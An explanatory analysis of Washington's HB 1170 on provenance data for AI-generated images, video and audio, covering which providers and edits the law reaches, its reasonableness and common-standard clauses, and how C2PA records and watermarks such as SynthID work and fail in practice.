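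The House declined to exempt this kind of model. Amendment 1637, which Penner also proposed, would have excluded anyone who provides a model under an open source license with publicly available weights. It failed on February 13, 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's copy. Releasing a model openly therefore doesn't exempt its provider by itself. But the House's definition then used the computing and revenue tests, which the Senate later replaced, so the vote is weak evidence of how the final definition applies.

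Some makers of open-weight models also run a public website where people can try the model. The maker can count those users, and having more than a million a month on the website alone is enough for coverage. Someone who retrains a downloaded model and publishes the result has arguably produced a new system, with its own user count. A site that only stores the files for download has not created or coded the model.

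### Apps built on another company's model

Suppose one company trains an image model and sells access to it through an API. A second company uses that service to build a portrait app with three million monthly users. When someone uploads a selfie, the app sends it to the first company's servers and displays the picture that comes back. At least one of these companies should have a provenance duty, but each can argue that it doesn't.

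The stronger argument is that the app maker produced a generative AI system. The phrase "codes, or otherwise produces" is broad, consumers can reach the app, and the three million users are the app's users. The January 2026 draft also treated building a product on a model as producing a system, though it covered only companies that had trained the model as well. The app maker can argue that the model generates the images and the app only sells access to it. That argument is strongest if the app maker adds almost nothing to the service it buys, and weakest if it runs its own modified copy of an open-weight model.

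The model maker can argue that the business-to-business clause excludes it because its only customer is another company. If it has no consumer product of its own, it can also argue that its system isn't publicly accessible for personal use. The attorney general could answer that the clause excludes the license between the two companies but not the consumer's later use of the model. In the House, Barnard's amendment 1551 (Washington State Legislature copy) exempted a license from the old license rule only if it was for internal business purposes and the customer would not offer the system to the general public. The act has no such condition, which helps the model maker.

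Opponents of the House bill told the Senate technology committee that its revised language created "ambiguity for deployers", companies that put AI systems into use but may not have built them. They were describing an earlier version, but the complaint applies at least as well to the final text.

A large model maker might add provenance data to everything its service returns, because it already does so for its own consumer products. But if the app maker isn't a covered provider, nothing in the act stops it from removing that data before the customer sees the picture. If a court accepted both companies' arguments, neither would have any duty under HB 1170 for the portraits those three million people make.

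## Which images, video and audio are covered

The marking requirements in section 2 of the enacted law apply only to images, video, audio and combinations of them that a covered provider's generative AI system created or "materially altered". The law defines "materially altered" but not "created".

The law covers content altered by AI as well as content created by it, but the brief summary in the Washington House staff report on the final bill mentions only content "created by their systems." The report's longer account includes both. A company whose AI product only edits people's own photos might wrongly conclude from the brief summary that it has no duty under the law.

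### Written text and computer code

The act doesn't apply to essays, emails or computer programs, because coverage depends on the form of the output, regardless of what it communicates. If someone asks a chatbot to write a fake eviction notice, the text needs no provenance data, but a picture of the notice on a landlord's letterhead does, even if the chatbot makes it in the same conversation.

A screenshot of a chatbot's written answer is an image, but the user's phone created it, so the chatbot's maker has no duty to mark it. In a slide deck made by a chatbot, the generated illustrations need provenance data, unlike the bullet points. It is less clear whether the law covers three-dimensional models, because they become images only when other software renders them.

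### When a system "creates" content

The act sets no minimum size or importance for "created" content, so a generated birthday card needs provenance data just as a generated photograph of a riot does. The act's list of minor modifications doesn't exempt created content, because it limits only the meaning of "materially altered".

Some AI photo editors generate a complete new picture from the uploaded one, so every pixel comes from the model even if the user only asked for a brighter sky. The attorney general could argue that the system created this picture rather than altered an existing one, and that it doesn't matter how small the visible change was.

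That reading probably goes too far, because brightening a photo would be exempt in one app but not in another, depending on how the software works internally, and the list of minor modifications would lose much of its effect. A more sensible reading treats the output as an alteration if it is still recognizably the user's photo, and as a creation if the upload was only a starting point, such as a child's sketch that becomes a realistic landscape. But the act doesn't draw this line, so makers of such editors face some legal risk.

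### The data clause and the meaning clause

The Washington State Legislature's January 2026 draft would have required an option to visibly label content that a system "created or altered", but it did not define "altered". The Senate Environment, Energy and Technology Committee added the word "materially" and a definition, and the final act keeps both.

HB 1170 defines a material alteration as "a significant change that substantially alters the data in content". The definition excludes minor modifications that don't significantly change the "perceived content or meaning".

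These clauses can lead to different conclusions about the same edit. In a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo of a street protest, making the colors warmer changes nearly all of the 12 million pixels, but the photo still shows the same protest. Rewriting one placard, in an area of 300 by 100 pixels, changes only 0.25% of the picture but can make a supporter of a cause look like an opponent.

The warmer photo is an easy case because the statute lists color changes as minor and this one doesn't change the meaning. The placard is much harder because a provider can argue that changing a quarter of one percent of the pixels does not "substantially" alter the data. If that is right, the edit falls outside the definition even if it changes the meaning, because the meaning clause only excludes edits.

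The attorney general's best answer is that "data in content" means the information a picture conveys. Counting pixels instead would leave out some of the most deceptive edits, and the result would depend on how much background the photographer included. The information reading serves the sponsor's stated aim better, but it fits the word "data" poorly. Elsewhere the act uses "data" for material that computers process, such as "provenance data" and the data that trains statistical models. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

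Summit Law Group describes material alteration using only the data clause. It notes that the act gives no examples and advises providers to work out a standard with their engineers and lawyers. A standard based only on Summit's summary would leave out the effect on meaning.

### The list of minor modifications

The statute lists these edits as minor:

- changes to brightness, contrast or color
- sharpening
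- saturating
- applying filters
- resizing, scaling and cropping
- format conversions
- resampling, which recalculates a file at a different resolution or sampling rate
- denoising, which removes graininess or similar interference
- removal of background noise in audio

People make most of these edits with conventional software, which the provenance duty doesn't cover anyway. The list matters when a generative AI system makes the edit.

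A listed edit may still lose its exemption if it changes the meaning. The clause excludes minor modifications "that do not lead to" significant changes, with no comma before "that". Under the Washington State Legislature's *Bill Drafting Guide*, drafters use "that" without a comma when the words after it are essential to the sentence's meaning. On this reading, cropping is exempt only when it leaves the perceived content and meaning largely intact. A provider could reply that the Legislature named cropping and filters without qualification so that companies wouldn't have to judge every edit. The wording favors the attorney general on this point, although the edit would still have to satisfy the data clause.

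It is also unclear whether the list is complete, because the Ways and Means amendment kept the word "include" but cut "but are not limited to".

Washington courts usually treat a list after "includes" as open and a list after "means" as closed. The Washington Supreme Court's *Queets Band of Indians v. State* (1984) states this rule, and the drafting guide makes the same distinction. Summit also calls the listed edits "examples".

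The 1984 case is weaker support for an open list than its rule suggests. The statute there used "means and includes" to define which jurisdictions' vehicle registrations Washington would recognize, so the court found the rule unhelpful. It then inferred that the Legislature had intentionally left Indian tribes off a specific list. Someone arguing that the list in HB 1170 is closed could use the same inference.

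The deleted words support that argument too. Section 5 of the act still uses "including, but not limited to", which suggests that the drafters knew how to mark a list as open. In 2025, a federal appeals court cited that 2003 Washington decision, *State v. Delgado*, for the presumption that such omissions are intentional, according to the case index Syfert. LawProse, which publishes lessons on legal writing, considers the longer phrase unnecessary because "including" already implies that a list is incomplete. But it warns that some courts have read "including" as introducing a complete list.

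The Washington State Legislature's Senate staff report doesn't mention the deletion. The usual rule probably still applies, which would leave room for unlisted edits that resemble the listed ones. The question makes fairly little practical difference. Correcting red-eye, for example, isn't on the list, but it hardly counts as a significant change that substantially alters the data.

### Crops, filters and generative fill

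Suppose an AI tool reframes a photo of two politicians shaking hands to fit a phone screen, and cuts one of them out. The provider would point out that "cropping" is on the list and that the tool left the remaining pixels alone. The attorney general would have a good case for coverage, because the edit removed the handshake and half the picture's data. If the missing person stood at the edge and the tool removed only a tenth of the frame, the provider would have a stronger argument under the data clause.

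Whether the law covers face filters depends largely on what "filter" means. In photo editing, a filter traditionally applies one effect to the whole picture, such as black and white. In selfie apps, it can also reshape a jaw or make the user look 80. The neighboring items on the list are technical adjustments such as sharpening, and courts often interpret a word in a list by its neighbors, which favors the traditional meaning. The provider's best reply is that people commonly used the word for selfie effects well before 2026, and the Legislature didn't exclude those effects.

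Even if the provider wins that argument, a filter that gives someone a different face seems to change the perceived content significantly, while light skin smoothing probably doesn't. The act gives no way to tell how much smoothing counts as a significant change.

It is unclear whether the part of a picture added by generative fill counts as "created" on its own. If a user fills an empty corner of a beach photo with more sand, the provider can argue that the change is small and that nobody would see the photo differently. The attorney general could argue that the new patch is itself an image the system created, so the definition of "materially altered" doesn't matter. But almost every generative edit produces some new pixels, so this argument would leave the separate rule for altered content with little purpose. A court would more likely judge the photo as a whole. If the user adds a police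 car instead of sand, the photo's meaning changes, and the result depends on how the court reads "data".

Removing an object presents the same difficulty. The list mentions removal only for background noise in audio, so erasing a trash can from a wedding photo can count as minor only if the list is not exhaustive. Erasing a gun from a crime scene photo clearly changes what the photo shows, but if the gun is small, the provider can still rely on the data clause.

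Twenty minor edits in a row may make a face look like a different person's, even if no single edit was significant. The act doesn't specify whether to compare the final picture with the original or with the version just before the last edit. Comparing it with the original would better reflect what viewers see, but a provider may never have had the original if the user made the earlier edits in another app.

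### Voices, dubbing and collages

Removing traffic noise from an interview is a listed modification, and a tool used solely for noise reduction is exempt anyway. It is less clear how the law treats removing background sound that matters, such as a second voice on a recorded call telling the speaker what to say. Some cleanup tools regenerate the speaker's voice instead of just removing the noise. If the words and voice still sound the same, the provider can reasonably call the result an improved recording. The attorney general's best counterargument is that the system created new audio.

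A cloned voice that speaks new sentences is easier to classify than a real recording in which a cloned voice replaces one word. When the voice speaks new sentences, the system has created new audio, even though the user supplied a sample of a real person's voice. Replacing one word may put only half a second of new audio in a one-minute recording, less than one percent of it, but it can change "I did" to "I didn't".

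AI dubbing can translate a speech into Spanish, imitate the speaker's voice and alter the lips to match. The audio needs provenance data because the system created the new soundtrack. The video may need it too, since the meaning clause refers to "perceived content or meaning", and viewers see and hear a person speaking a language that the person may not know. The provider's best counterargument is that a faithful translation preserves the meaning and that the mouth takes up little of each frame. The final act omits the House's exemption for real-time translation, which might have helped the provider.

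Suppose an artist generates 40 pictures and arranges them into a collage using ordinary software. The provider had to include provenance data in each picture when its system created it. The artist made the collage, though one could argue that it is still AI-created content because every piece came from the system. But the provider can't add data to a file it never handles, and the act doesn't require the artist to add any. If the artist asks an AI system to combine the pictures instead, the result is probably content that the system created.

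### Content from before February 2027 or from outside Washington

The act has no section on older content. Under the drafting guide, Washington statutes apply only to the future unless they provide otherwise, and they take effect at the first moment of their effective date. A provider therefore doesn't have to mark pictures its system made before February 1, 2027. Courts sometimes apply laws about procedure or remedies retroactively, but a duty to put data into content doesn't fit either category well.

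The law does not exempt older AI models. If a provider released an image generator in 2025 and still offers it in February 2027, its new pictures must carry provenance data. The provider must also mark an old picture if its system materially alters that picture after the law takes effect.

The law is less clear about pictures that were generated before it took effect and are stored in a user's account. Someone might generate a picture in January 2027 and download it in March, when the provider could easily add the data. But the duty applies to content that the system created, and the system finished creating this picture before the law took effect, so the provider probably has no duty to mark it.

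The act requires the AI system to be accessible in Washington, but it doesn't limit coverage by where people make or view the content. Read literally, it therefore requires a covered provider to include provenance data in a picture that someone in Ohio generates, even if nobody in Washington sees it. A provider could argue that a state law should apply only to conduct connected to the state, and section 4 does let the attorney general sue on behalf of Washington residents. But section 4 also allows suits in the name of the state, without mentioning where the content was made. The argument for coverage is stronger if the picture reaches viewers in Washington.

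Adding provenance data only for users in Washington would be risky for a provider, because the law doesn't limit the requirement to those users and files easily cross state lines. But a system that isn't accessible in Washington doesn't make its developer a covered provider, so a picture made with it can circulate in Seattle without any provenance data.

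## What the provenance data must do

Section 2 of HB 1170, as enacted, applies when a covered provider's system creates or materially alters an image, video or audio file. The provider must include provenance data that lets a user assess whether the provider's own system made or materially altered the file, and must use reasonable methods to make that data difficult to remove or tamper with. The act doesn't settle whether the provider must also supply a way to read the data, which matters most for companies that rely on a secret watermark.

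### Letting a user assess the origin

Section 2(1) doesn't list what the data must contain, but the data has to connect the file to one provider's system. A metadata tag that reads only "made with AI" probably fails, because it doesn't show which provider's system made the file. A company name, a product name or a code that software can match to the company should be enough. The Washington Senate staff report refers more loosely to "an AI system", which would make a generic tag sufficient.

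The user only has to be able to assess whether the system "created or materially altered" the file, so the data doesn't have to show which of the two happened or which part of a picture was changed. A provider may put the same marker on a fully synthetic image of a beach and on a family photo with a replaced sky.

The law's word "assess" seems to demand less than "determine", the word used in Summit Law's *What lawyers and AI companies need to know about Washington's HB 1170*. A detector that reports a probability could therefore be good enough. A missing marker proves little, because someone may have removed it.

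The act doesn't define "user". In section 1, "monthly users" are people who use the AI system. If the word has the same meaning in section 2, a provider could comply by letting only its account holders check files. In the Washington State Legislature's January 2026 draft, which had similar wording, the user was whoever used the detection tool. That draft supports a broader meaning, and so does common sense, since the person who asked for a picture already knows where it came from. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), a bill that passed both houses there, avoids the problem by defining users to include residents who use online platforms as well as those who use AI systems.

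### What "commercially and technically reasonable" means

The phrase "commercially and technically reasonable" limits both the duty to include provenance data and the duty to protect it. A provider has to include the data only "to the extent" that doing so is commercially and technically reasonable, so it might have no duty to include the data in a type of file for which no reasonable method exists. To protect the data, a provider must use "commercially and technically reasonable methods". The word "and" means a method must be reasonable in both ways, so a provider need not use one that works well but costs far too much, or a cheap one that ruins the sound.

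The sentence about letting users assess origin has no reasonableness limit, but the House staff report on the Senate's changes describes all of subsection (1) as subject to reasonableness. The difference would matter if a provider admitted that it could reasonably include data but argued that making the data readable was too expensive, an argument that fails under the literal text.

The act doesn't define the phrase either. Washington has a statutory test for half of it, "commercially reasonable," in the law on how lenders may sell property pledged for a loan. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 62A.9A-627 Determination of whether conduct was commercially reasonable* (2023), a sale is commercially reasonable if the lender sells in the usual manner on a recognized market, gets the current market price, or otherwise follows reasonable practices among dealers in that type of property.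 A sale isn't unreasonable just because another method would have brought in more money.

Applied to AI content, this test would help providers that use the same methods as their competitors. The attorney general could not win just by showing that some other watermark survives more editing. But the analogy is loose, because HB 1170 doesn't refer to the lending statute, which concerns established markets and has no test of technical reasonableness. The lending statute also protects "reasonable commercial practices", so an industry-wide habit isn't automatically a defense. If every large provider left its audio unmarked, a court could still find that unreasonable.

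Comparison with other states' bills shows how much the word "commercially" adds. Utah's bill requires the data to include certain facts as far as is "technically feasible and reasonable", so any argument about cost must rest on the general word "reasonable". The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1786* (2026), in the version the Arizona House passed in April, shares much of Washington's wording but applies a reasonableness limit only to the duty to protect the data, not to the duty to include it.

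A provider that wants to show a method was unreasonable will need specific evidence. For a hidden watermark, this could include the computing cost per file, the delay it adds to a live conversation, listening tests in which people notice the watermark, and the rate at which the detector wrongly flags human work. General complaints will carry less weight. Opponents' testimony about unreliable watermarks, in the Washington State Legislature's final House staff report, is mainly relevant to how long a watermark lasts. It does little to excuse a provider that includes no provenance data at all, because metadata would also satisfy the requirement.

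A provider would have to show that every available method was unreasonable to escape the duty for a type of content. That will be difficult for an ordinary downloadable picture. It is much easier for a synthetic voice that an app plays aloud without giving the user a file, because there is no file to hold metadata and a watermark may not survive being played through a loudspeaker. Arizona's bill addresses this by covering only content that is "available to be shared" outside the system. Washington's act has no equivalent, so providers of live voices will have to rely on the reasonableness limit.

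The attorney general would probably answer by pointing to the industry's own conduct and its testimony in favor of the reasonableness standards. Supporters had told a Senate committee that companies were already implementing California's law. A provider that already marks its output for Europe would also struggle to call the same method unreasonable in Washington. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave August 2, 2026 as the date the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act would begin to apply. The lack of a final federal standard is also a weak excuse, since the House refused to delay the duties until one existed.

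It is unclear whether the test depends on a provider's own resources. Suppose one person runs a free portrait app with 1.5 million monthly users and almost no income. The lending statute's test is based on industry practice, which would hold the developer to the same standard as a large company. The phrase "to the extent" leaves more room for individual circumstances. The developer would have a good argument against having to design a new watermark, but not against having to use free software to attach a signed record.

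The act doesn't assign the burden of proof. The House refused to put a heavy burden on the attorney general, but that vote doesn't shift the burden to providers. In practice, providers hold most of the data on costs and tests, so they will have to produce it if they want a court to consider it.

### Removal, tampering and common standards

Compliance with subsection (2) depends on the provider's methods, so the attorney general can't prove a violation just by finding a picture that has lost its provenance data. The final act omits the January draft's express protection for accidental loss, but a provider can make nearly the same argument from the word "methods". That argument fails if the provider causes the loss. For example, if its app removes the metadata when a user downloads a picture, the file the user receives arguably never included any.

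The January draft mentioned only removal, and the words "or tamper with" were added later. They cover someone who edits the data so that a competitor appears to have made the picture. They probably don't cover someone who attaches a false record to a genuine photograph, because that file has none of the provider's data to protect.

The act also dropped the January draft's option of making hidden data "recoverable". Under that option, a provider might have kept a fingerprint of each picture (a compact description of its appearance) and used it to find the original record after someone stripped the data from the file. A provider that relies on this method now has to argue that it makes the data difficult to remove, which is hard to argue if someone can remove the data with one click.

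Providers can avoid most of these arguments by adopting a common standard. Under HB 1170, using "a commonly supported technical standard for watermarking or metadata" is "considered compliant with this subsection". The law's example is the C2PA specification. The clause has no exception for data that is easy to remove, so a provider that attaches C2PA records complies with the durability duty even though a screenshot usually doesn't preserve metadata. Because the clause uses "or", the provider doesn't need a watermark as well. Arizona's bill protects the use of a standard for "watermarking and metadata", which suggests that a provider there would need both.

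This protection covers only durability. The clause ends with "this subsection", while neighboring provisions use "this section" and "this chapter", so the drafters evidently distinguished between these terms. Suppose a provider attaches a correctly signed C2PA record that lists a color change and a resize but omits the AI-generated person in the foreground. The record complies with subsection (2), but the provider has still violated subsection (1) because nobody can use the record to assess whether the provider's system materially altered the picture. A complete record that identifies the provider's AI system should satisfy both subsections, but it satisfies subsection (1) because of what it contains.

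The law also doesn't define "commonly supported." A company's private watermark isn't a common standard just because the company puts it on a billion images. It is less clear whether the watermark qualifies if the company publishes the method and several competitors adopt it. A provider may still use a method that doesn't qualify as a standard, but must then defend it as reasonable.

Axios reported that a visible watermark on an image could meet the law's requirement. A company logo in the corner would help people identify the source, but anyone can crop it out. A faint logo repeated across the whole picture would be easier to defend.

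### Information about people

Under Section 2(3), providers do not have to include "any information relating to an identified or reasonably identifiable individual". That phrase covers more than names. It probably includes an account number that the provider can match to a customer, and a request for a picture of a named neighbor.

The clause limits only what the state can require, so a provider that puts a customer's account name in every file doesn't violate HB 1170, although a privacy law might forbid it. The January draft allowed personal information in the hidden disclosure only if the user had "affirmatively chosen" to add it, but the final act has no such condition. Arizona's bill bars personal information, as far as is reasonable, unless the user elects to include it and the provider agrees. That clause had required such information until the Arizona House rewrote it, according to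 the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1786*.

If a developer works alone and trades under their own name, the provider's name is also information about an identifiable individual. The clause might therefore let the developer refuse to include it, but they would still have to let users assess the file's origin, perhaps by using the app's name.

### Whether a provider must offer a reader

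The most important open question in section 2 is how people will read the provenance data, because most of it can't be seen without software and the act doesn't mention software for reading it.

*Branson v. Washington Fine Wine & Spirits, LLC* (Madsen, 2025) shows how the Washington Supreme Court would probably interpret HB 1170. The case concerned a law that requires employers to disclose pay in job postings, and whether a "job applicant" who sues under it must have applied in good faith. The court started with the ordinary meaning of the words and refused to add a "bona fide" condition that the Legislature had left out. It then checked earlier drafts of the pay disclosure bill in case the term was ambiguous, meaning open to more than one reasonable reading.

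The argument that users must have a way to read the provenance data starts with the word "allow". The data "must allow a user to assess" the file's origin, and data that no user can read doesn't allow that. The Senate committee's text already required providers to include provenance data. If including it were enough, the sentence in Senator Liias's amendment would have added little except a rule about what the data encodes. That sentence's wording also comes from the old detection tool requirement.

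European practice offers some support. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content*, the EU's code of practice treats providing detection mechanisms, in most cases free of charge, as part of making output detectable. But the code is voluntary, and it includes this step explicitly, which Washington's act does not.

The case against also starts with the text, because the sentence describes the data and doesn't tell the provider to offer, publish or link to anything. *Branson* strongly supports this reading, because a court that would not add two words to "job applicant" is unlikely to add a requirement for a whole product to this act. The drafting history supports it too, since the Washington State Legislature's committee amendment struck the detection tool requirement. Legislators who want a reading tool can require one explicitly, as in the Illinois General Assembly's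 *SB3263* (2026), a bill that would require a free "provenance label reading tool".

Opponents of a reader duty can also argue that the Liias sentence still has an effect without one, because it requires a readable format and lets others supply the reader. Anyone can open a C2PA record with free third-party software, for example.

That explanation is persuasive, but if providers don't have to build a reader because third-party readers exist, the same reasoning doesn't excuse a provider whose data no third party can read. The best interpretation is therefore that users must be able to get some tool that reads the data. If a suitable one already exists, the provider doesn't have to build one or even link to it. If none exists, the provider has to supply one or use a different kind of data.

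A company might put a hidden watermark in every picture and keep the only detector for its own staff. The watermark is provenance data because the company embedded it to verify origin, but someone who receives one of the pictures has no way to check it. On the reading above, the company violates subsection (1), even if the watermark is very difficult to remove. It also gets no protection under subsection (2), because its watermark isn't a common standard.

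The company's best defense is the trade secret clause in section 3, under which nothing in the act requires disclosure of a trade secret or of "confidential or proprietary information about the design or use" of an AI system. This should protect the company from having to publish its detection method or the secret key behind it. The clause is a weaker defense against having to offer a web page that accepts a picture and answers yes or no, because such a page reveals only the result. The company could reply that attackers would use those answers to learn how to defeat the watermark. The January draft addressed that risk by letting providers put reasonable limits on access to the tool.

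The word "use" could give the clause a much wider reach. A provider might claim that the fact that its system made a particular picture is confidential information about the system's use. A court would almost certainly reject this claim, because accepting it would cancel the act's main duty.

The law is less clear on whether the company could open its detector only to journalists or charge for each check. The final act has no rule on price, so a small fee may be lawful. A detector that only journalists can use doesn't let ordinary users assess anything. The cheapest solution is probably to add a C2PA record to each file alongside the watermark.

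| Method | Lets a user assess origin? | Meets the durability duty? |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record that identifies the provider's AI system | Yes | Yes, as a common standard |
| C2PA record that omits the AI's role | No | Yes, as a common standard |
| Private watermark with no public detector | Probably not | Depends on the evidence |
| Private watermark with a free public detector | Yes | Depends on the evidence |
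| Small visible logo in one corner | Probably | Probably not |

Guidance from the attorney general would help but might not settle the matter, because the act gives the office no express power to make rules. In *Branson*, the court declined to follow a state agency's complaint form that limited investigations to good-faith applicants, partly because the agency had no authority to make rules about that term.

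### What the act does not require

HB 1170 does not require any of the following:

- **A visible label.** A provider can comply with data that viewers will never notice.
- **The provider's name, the system's version, or a timestamp.** Utah's bill does require the time and date, as far as is feasible and reasonable.
- **Action by social media platforms.** A platform has no duty to look for provenance data, show it to users or preserve it. Under Utah's bill, platforms with more than two million monthly users must do the first two and may not knowingly strip standard-compliant data where keeping it is technically feasible.
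- **Data from cameras and phones.** Utah's bill covers recording devices that manufacturers produce for sale there from 2028.
- **Restraint by users.** Someone who deletes the metadata or blurs a watermark doesn't violate the act, even with the intention of passing the picture off as real. The act doesn't prohibit selling software for that purpose either.

A company that runs both a social network and a popular image generator must, as a covered provider, include the data and use reasonable methods to protect it, but it has no duties as a platform. If its generator adds metadata to a picture and its social network deletes that metadata on upload, the company can argue that the deletion happened on the platform side. The attorney general could reply that a method of protecting data isn't reasonable if the same company routinely deletes the data. But if the metadata follows the C2PA specification,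 the company can still invoke the protection for common standards.

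## How metadata and watermarks work, and how well they last

A signed record can hold a detailed history of a picture, but software often loses the record when someone copies or uploads the file. A watermark holds only a short code, but it usually survives ordinary handling because it is part of the picture itself. HB 1170 lets a provider use either one, so the provider's choice largely determines what a viewer can find out later.

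Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street in downtown Seattle and posts it during a storm. OpenAI says images from ChatGPT have both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, a type Google developed.

### How a generator makes a signed record

C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its specification, dated January 5, 2026. For the flood picture, the process has five main steps:

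1. The generator's software writes statements about the picture, such as which product created it. When software edits an existing picture, the statements list actions such as applying a filter.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the bytes of the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
3. It combines the statements and the hash into a single list and signs the list with a private key that only the signer should have.
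4. It attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. It can also add a time stamp from an independent service, so that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.
5. It puts the whole record into the picture's file. Because the record is inside the file it describes, the hash skips the bytes that the record occupies.

To check the picture, an app or website that opens these records computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature against the certificate, then looks for the authority behind the certificate on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA keeps one list for signers and another for time-stamp services, both as part of its conformance program (C2PA, 2025).

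The specification separates "valid" records from "trusted" ones. A record is valid if it is correctly formed, has not been changed since it was signed, and was signed while its certificate was in force. It is trusted if the certificate also traces back to a listed authority. Anyone with the right software can make a certificate in any name, so a record signed with a homemade certificate might pass as valid, but software that reads it shouldn't show it as trusted.

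If the user opens the flood picture in an editor that supports the standard and adds a fire truck, the editor writes a new record with a new hash and normally keeps the old record beside it. The editor can delete some of the earlier statements, such as a location, but it must note the deletion. It must not delete the earlier list of actions or the earlier hash. An editor that doesn't support the standard might drop the record, or leave it in a file that no longer matches the hash.

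### What a valid record proves

A trusted record in the flood picture would prove that the holder of OpenAI's signing key made certain statements about this exact file, and that neither the file nor the statements have changed since. It wouldn't prove that the statements are true. C2PA is designed so that viewers decide for themselves whether to believe the signer.

Viewers have little reason to doubt OpenAI when it says its own system made a picture, since it would know and gains nothing by lying. They have more reason to doubt an unfamiliar signer that says a dramatic photo came straight from a camera. Even an accurate camera record can't show whether somebody staged the scene.

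The signer also may not vouch for all of a file's metadata. For example, cameras often store a GPS position as ordinary metadata. The hash may protect that position from later changes, but under the specification the signer vouches for it only if they repeat it as their own statement.

A record can also mislead by leaving something out, because a signature doesn't prove that the list of edits is complete. A picture might have a valid record with no mention of AI and also a watermark from an AI generator. Each passes its own check, so a person who runs only one check won't see the conflict. In such a conflict, the watermark is usually the better guide to whether AI was involved, because detecting it is positive evidence of AI, while the record may be incomplete.

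### How a watermark detector decides

In a simplified example, a generator watermarks a picture of 400 by 400 pixels, or 160,000 in all. It has a secret list that randomly splits the pixels into two equal groups, A and B. It makes every pixel in A one step brighter, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and every pixel in B one step darker. People can't see the change.

The detector has the same list. It calculates the picture's score by subtracting the average brightness of group B from the average brightness of group A. In an unmarked picture, the groups should have nearly the same average, so the score should be close to 0. In a marked picture, it should be close to 2.

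These scores vary a little by chance. If the brightness of the pixels has a standard deviation of 50 steps, the standard deviation of the score is 50 × √(1/80,000 + 1/80,000), or 0.25. An intact marked picture scores about eight standard deviations higher than an unmarked one, so the detector can easily tell them apart.

Now suppose a website compresses the picture and halves the signal, so that marked pictures score 1 on average. The detector needs a threshold, above which it reports a watermark, and no threshold is free of errors:

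| Threshold | False alarms per million unmarked pictures | Share of damaged marked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | About 22,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | About 1,350 | 16% |
| 1.00 | About 32 | 50% |

At a low threshold, the detector finds nearly all of the damaged pictures but wrongly flags thousands of genuine photographs. Raising the threshold eliminates almost all of these false alarms, but the detector then misses half of the damaged pictures. At all three thresholds, it would miss fewer than one intact marked picture in 30,000. The provider could improve the results in every row by making the signal stronger, but a strong enough signal would become visible.

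### How SynthID differs from the simple version

SynthID replaces the secret list with two neural networks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder, which slightly changes a finished picture, and a decoder, which looks for the change. During training, software distorts the pictures between these two steps, so the networks learn a signal that can survive common edits. The pattern also depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy to another picture.

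The Google DeepMind team sets the threshold after training, by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms and testing the decoder on pictures it knows to be marked or unmarked. If a picture's score doesn't clearly resemble those of either group, the system can leave the picture unclassified.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model, including another company's. The version for outside partners can also hide a 136-bit message, and Gowal and colleagues describe using such messages to tell customers apart. This matters because HB 1170 requires data that lets a user assess whether a particular provider's system made the content. A "SynthID detected" result alone no longer shows whether a picture came from Google or OpenAI. OpenAI's checker checks specifically for watermarks from OpenAI.

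The team wanted watermarking to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image. A provider that calls watermarks commercially unreasonable because of the delay would have to explain why it couldn't come close to that target.

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about many of the pictures it flags if watermarked pictures are rare. Suppose a newsroom checks 100,000 pictures with a detector that flags 99.7% of watermarked pictures and 0.1% of the others. If 1,000 of the pictures are watermarked, the detector flags about 997 correctly and about 99 wrongly, so about 91% of the flagged pictures are watermarked. If only 100 are watermarked, it flags about 100 correctly and 100 wrongly. A service that screens billions of uploads would need a much stricter threshold.

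### How a watermark or fingerprint can recover a lost record

A provider can keep a copy of each signed record in an online database. If the record later disappears from the file, software can find the copy in two ways. The watermark can contain a reference to the stored record, or the software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search the database for a similar fingerprint.

A damaged watermark tends to cause missed matches, while a fingerprint search is more likely to match the wrong picture. Gowal and colleagues found that false matches increase as the fingerprint database grows, and that storage is expensive, so a provider may have to delete old fingerprints after a set time. To catch forged watermarks, they suggest counting a picture as the provider's only if it has the right watermark and also matches a stored fingerprint.

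A recovered record describes the original file, not the copy someone is looking at. If the user takes a screenshot of the flood picture and crops out a street sign, the record can show that OpenAI's system made the original, but the hash won't match the screenshot. The viewer has to compare the screenshot with the original by eye to see what changed. For this reason, C2PA doesn't let a watermark or fingerprint replace the hash.

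Recovery also works only if the provider stored the record in the first place, which HB 1170 doesn't require.

### One picture from creation to a social network

The flood picture starts with a signed record and a watermark, and loses much of that protection within a few ordinary steps.

| Step | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT creates the picture | Present | Present |
| The user downloads the original file | Normally present | Present |
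| The user takes a screenshot | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | Usually survives |
| The user posts the screenshot, and the network resizes and compresses it | Already lost | Often survives, but weaker |
| A viewer saves the post and uploads it to OpenAI's checker | Not found | Found if enough of the signal is left |

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, file format changes, and uploads and downloads among the things that can remove or break a signed record. It describes watermarks as more durable, particularly when someone takes a screenshot. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop and uploading it to another platform removed the metadata that many services use for labels.

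If someone posts the original file instead of a screenshot, the social network can read the record and label the post, even if it deletes the record from the copy it publishes. But if the network neither labels the post nor keeps the record, someone who sees the picture of the flooded street can check only the watermark, and wouldn't think to do that unless they already suspected the picture.

### How often platforms keep or show the data

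The Washington Post tested eight major social platforms by uploading an AI video with a digital marker that identified it as synthetic. All eight removed the marker from the published clip. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and it did so in the clip's description, where few people would see it. The test used only one video, so it can't give reliable rates for each platform.

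Indicator ran larger audits. In the first, in 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool.

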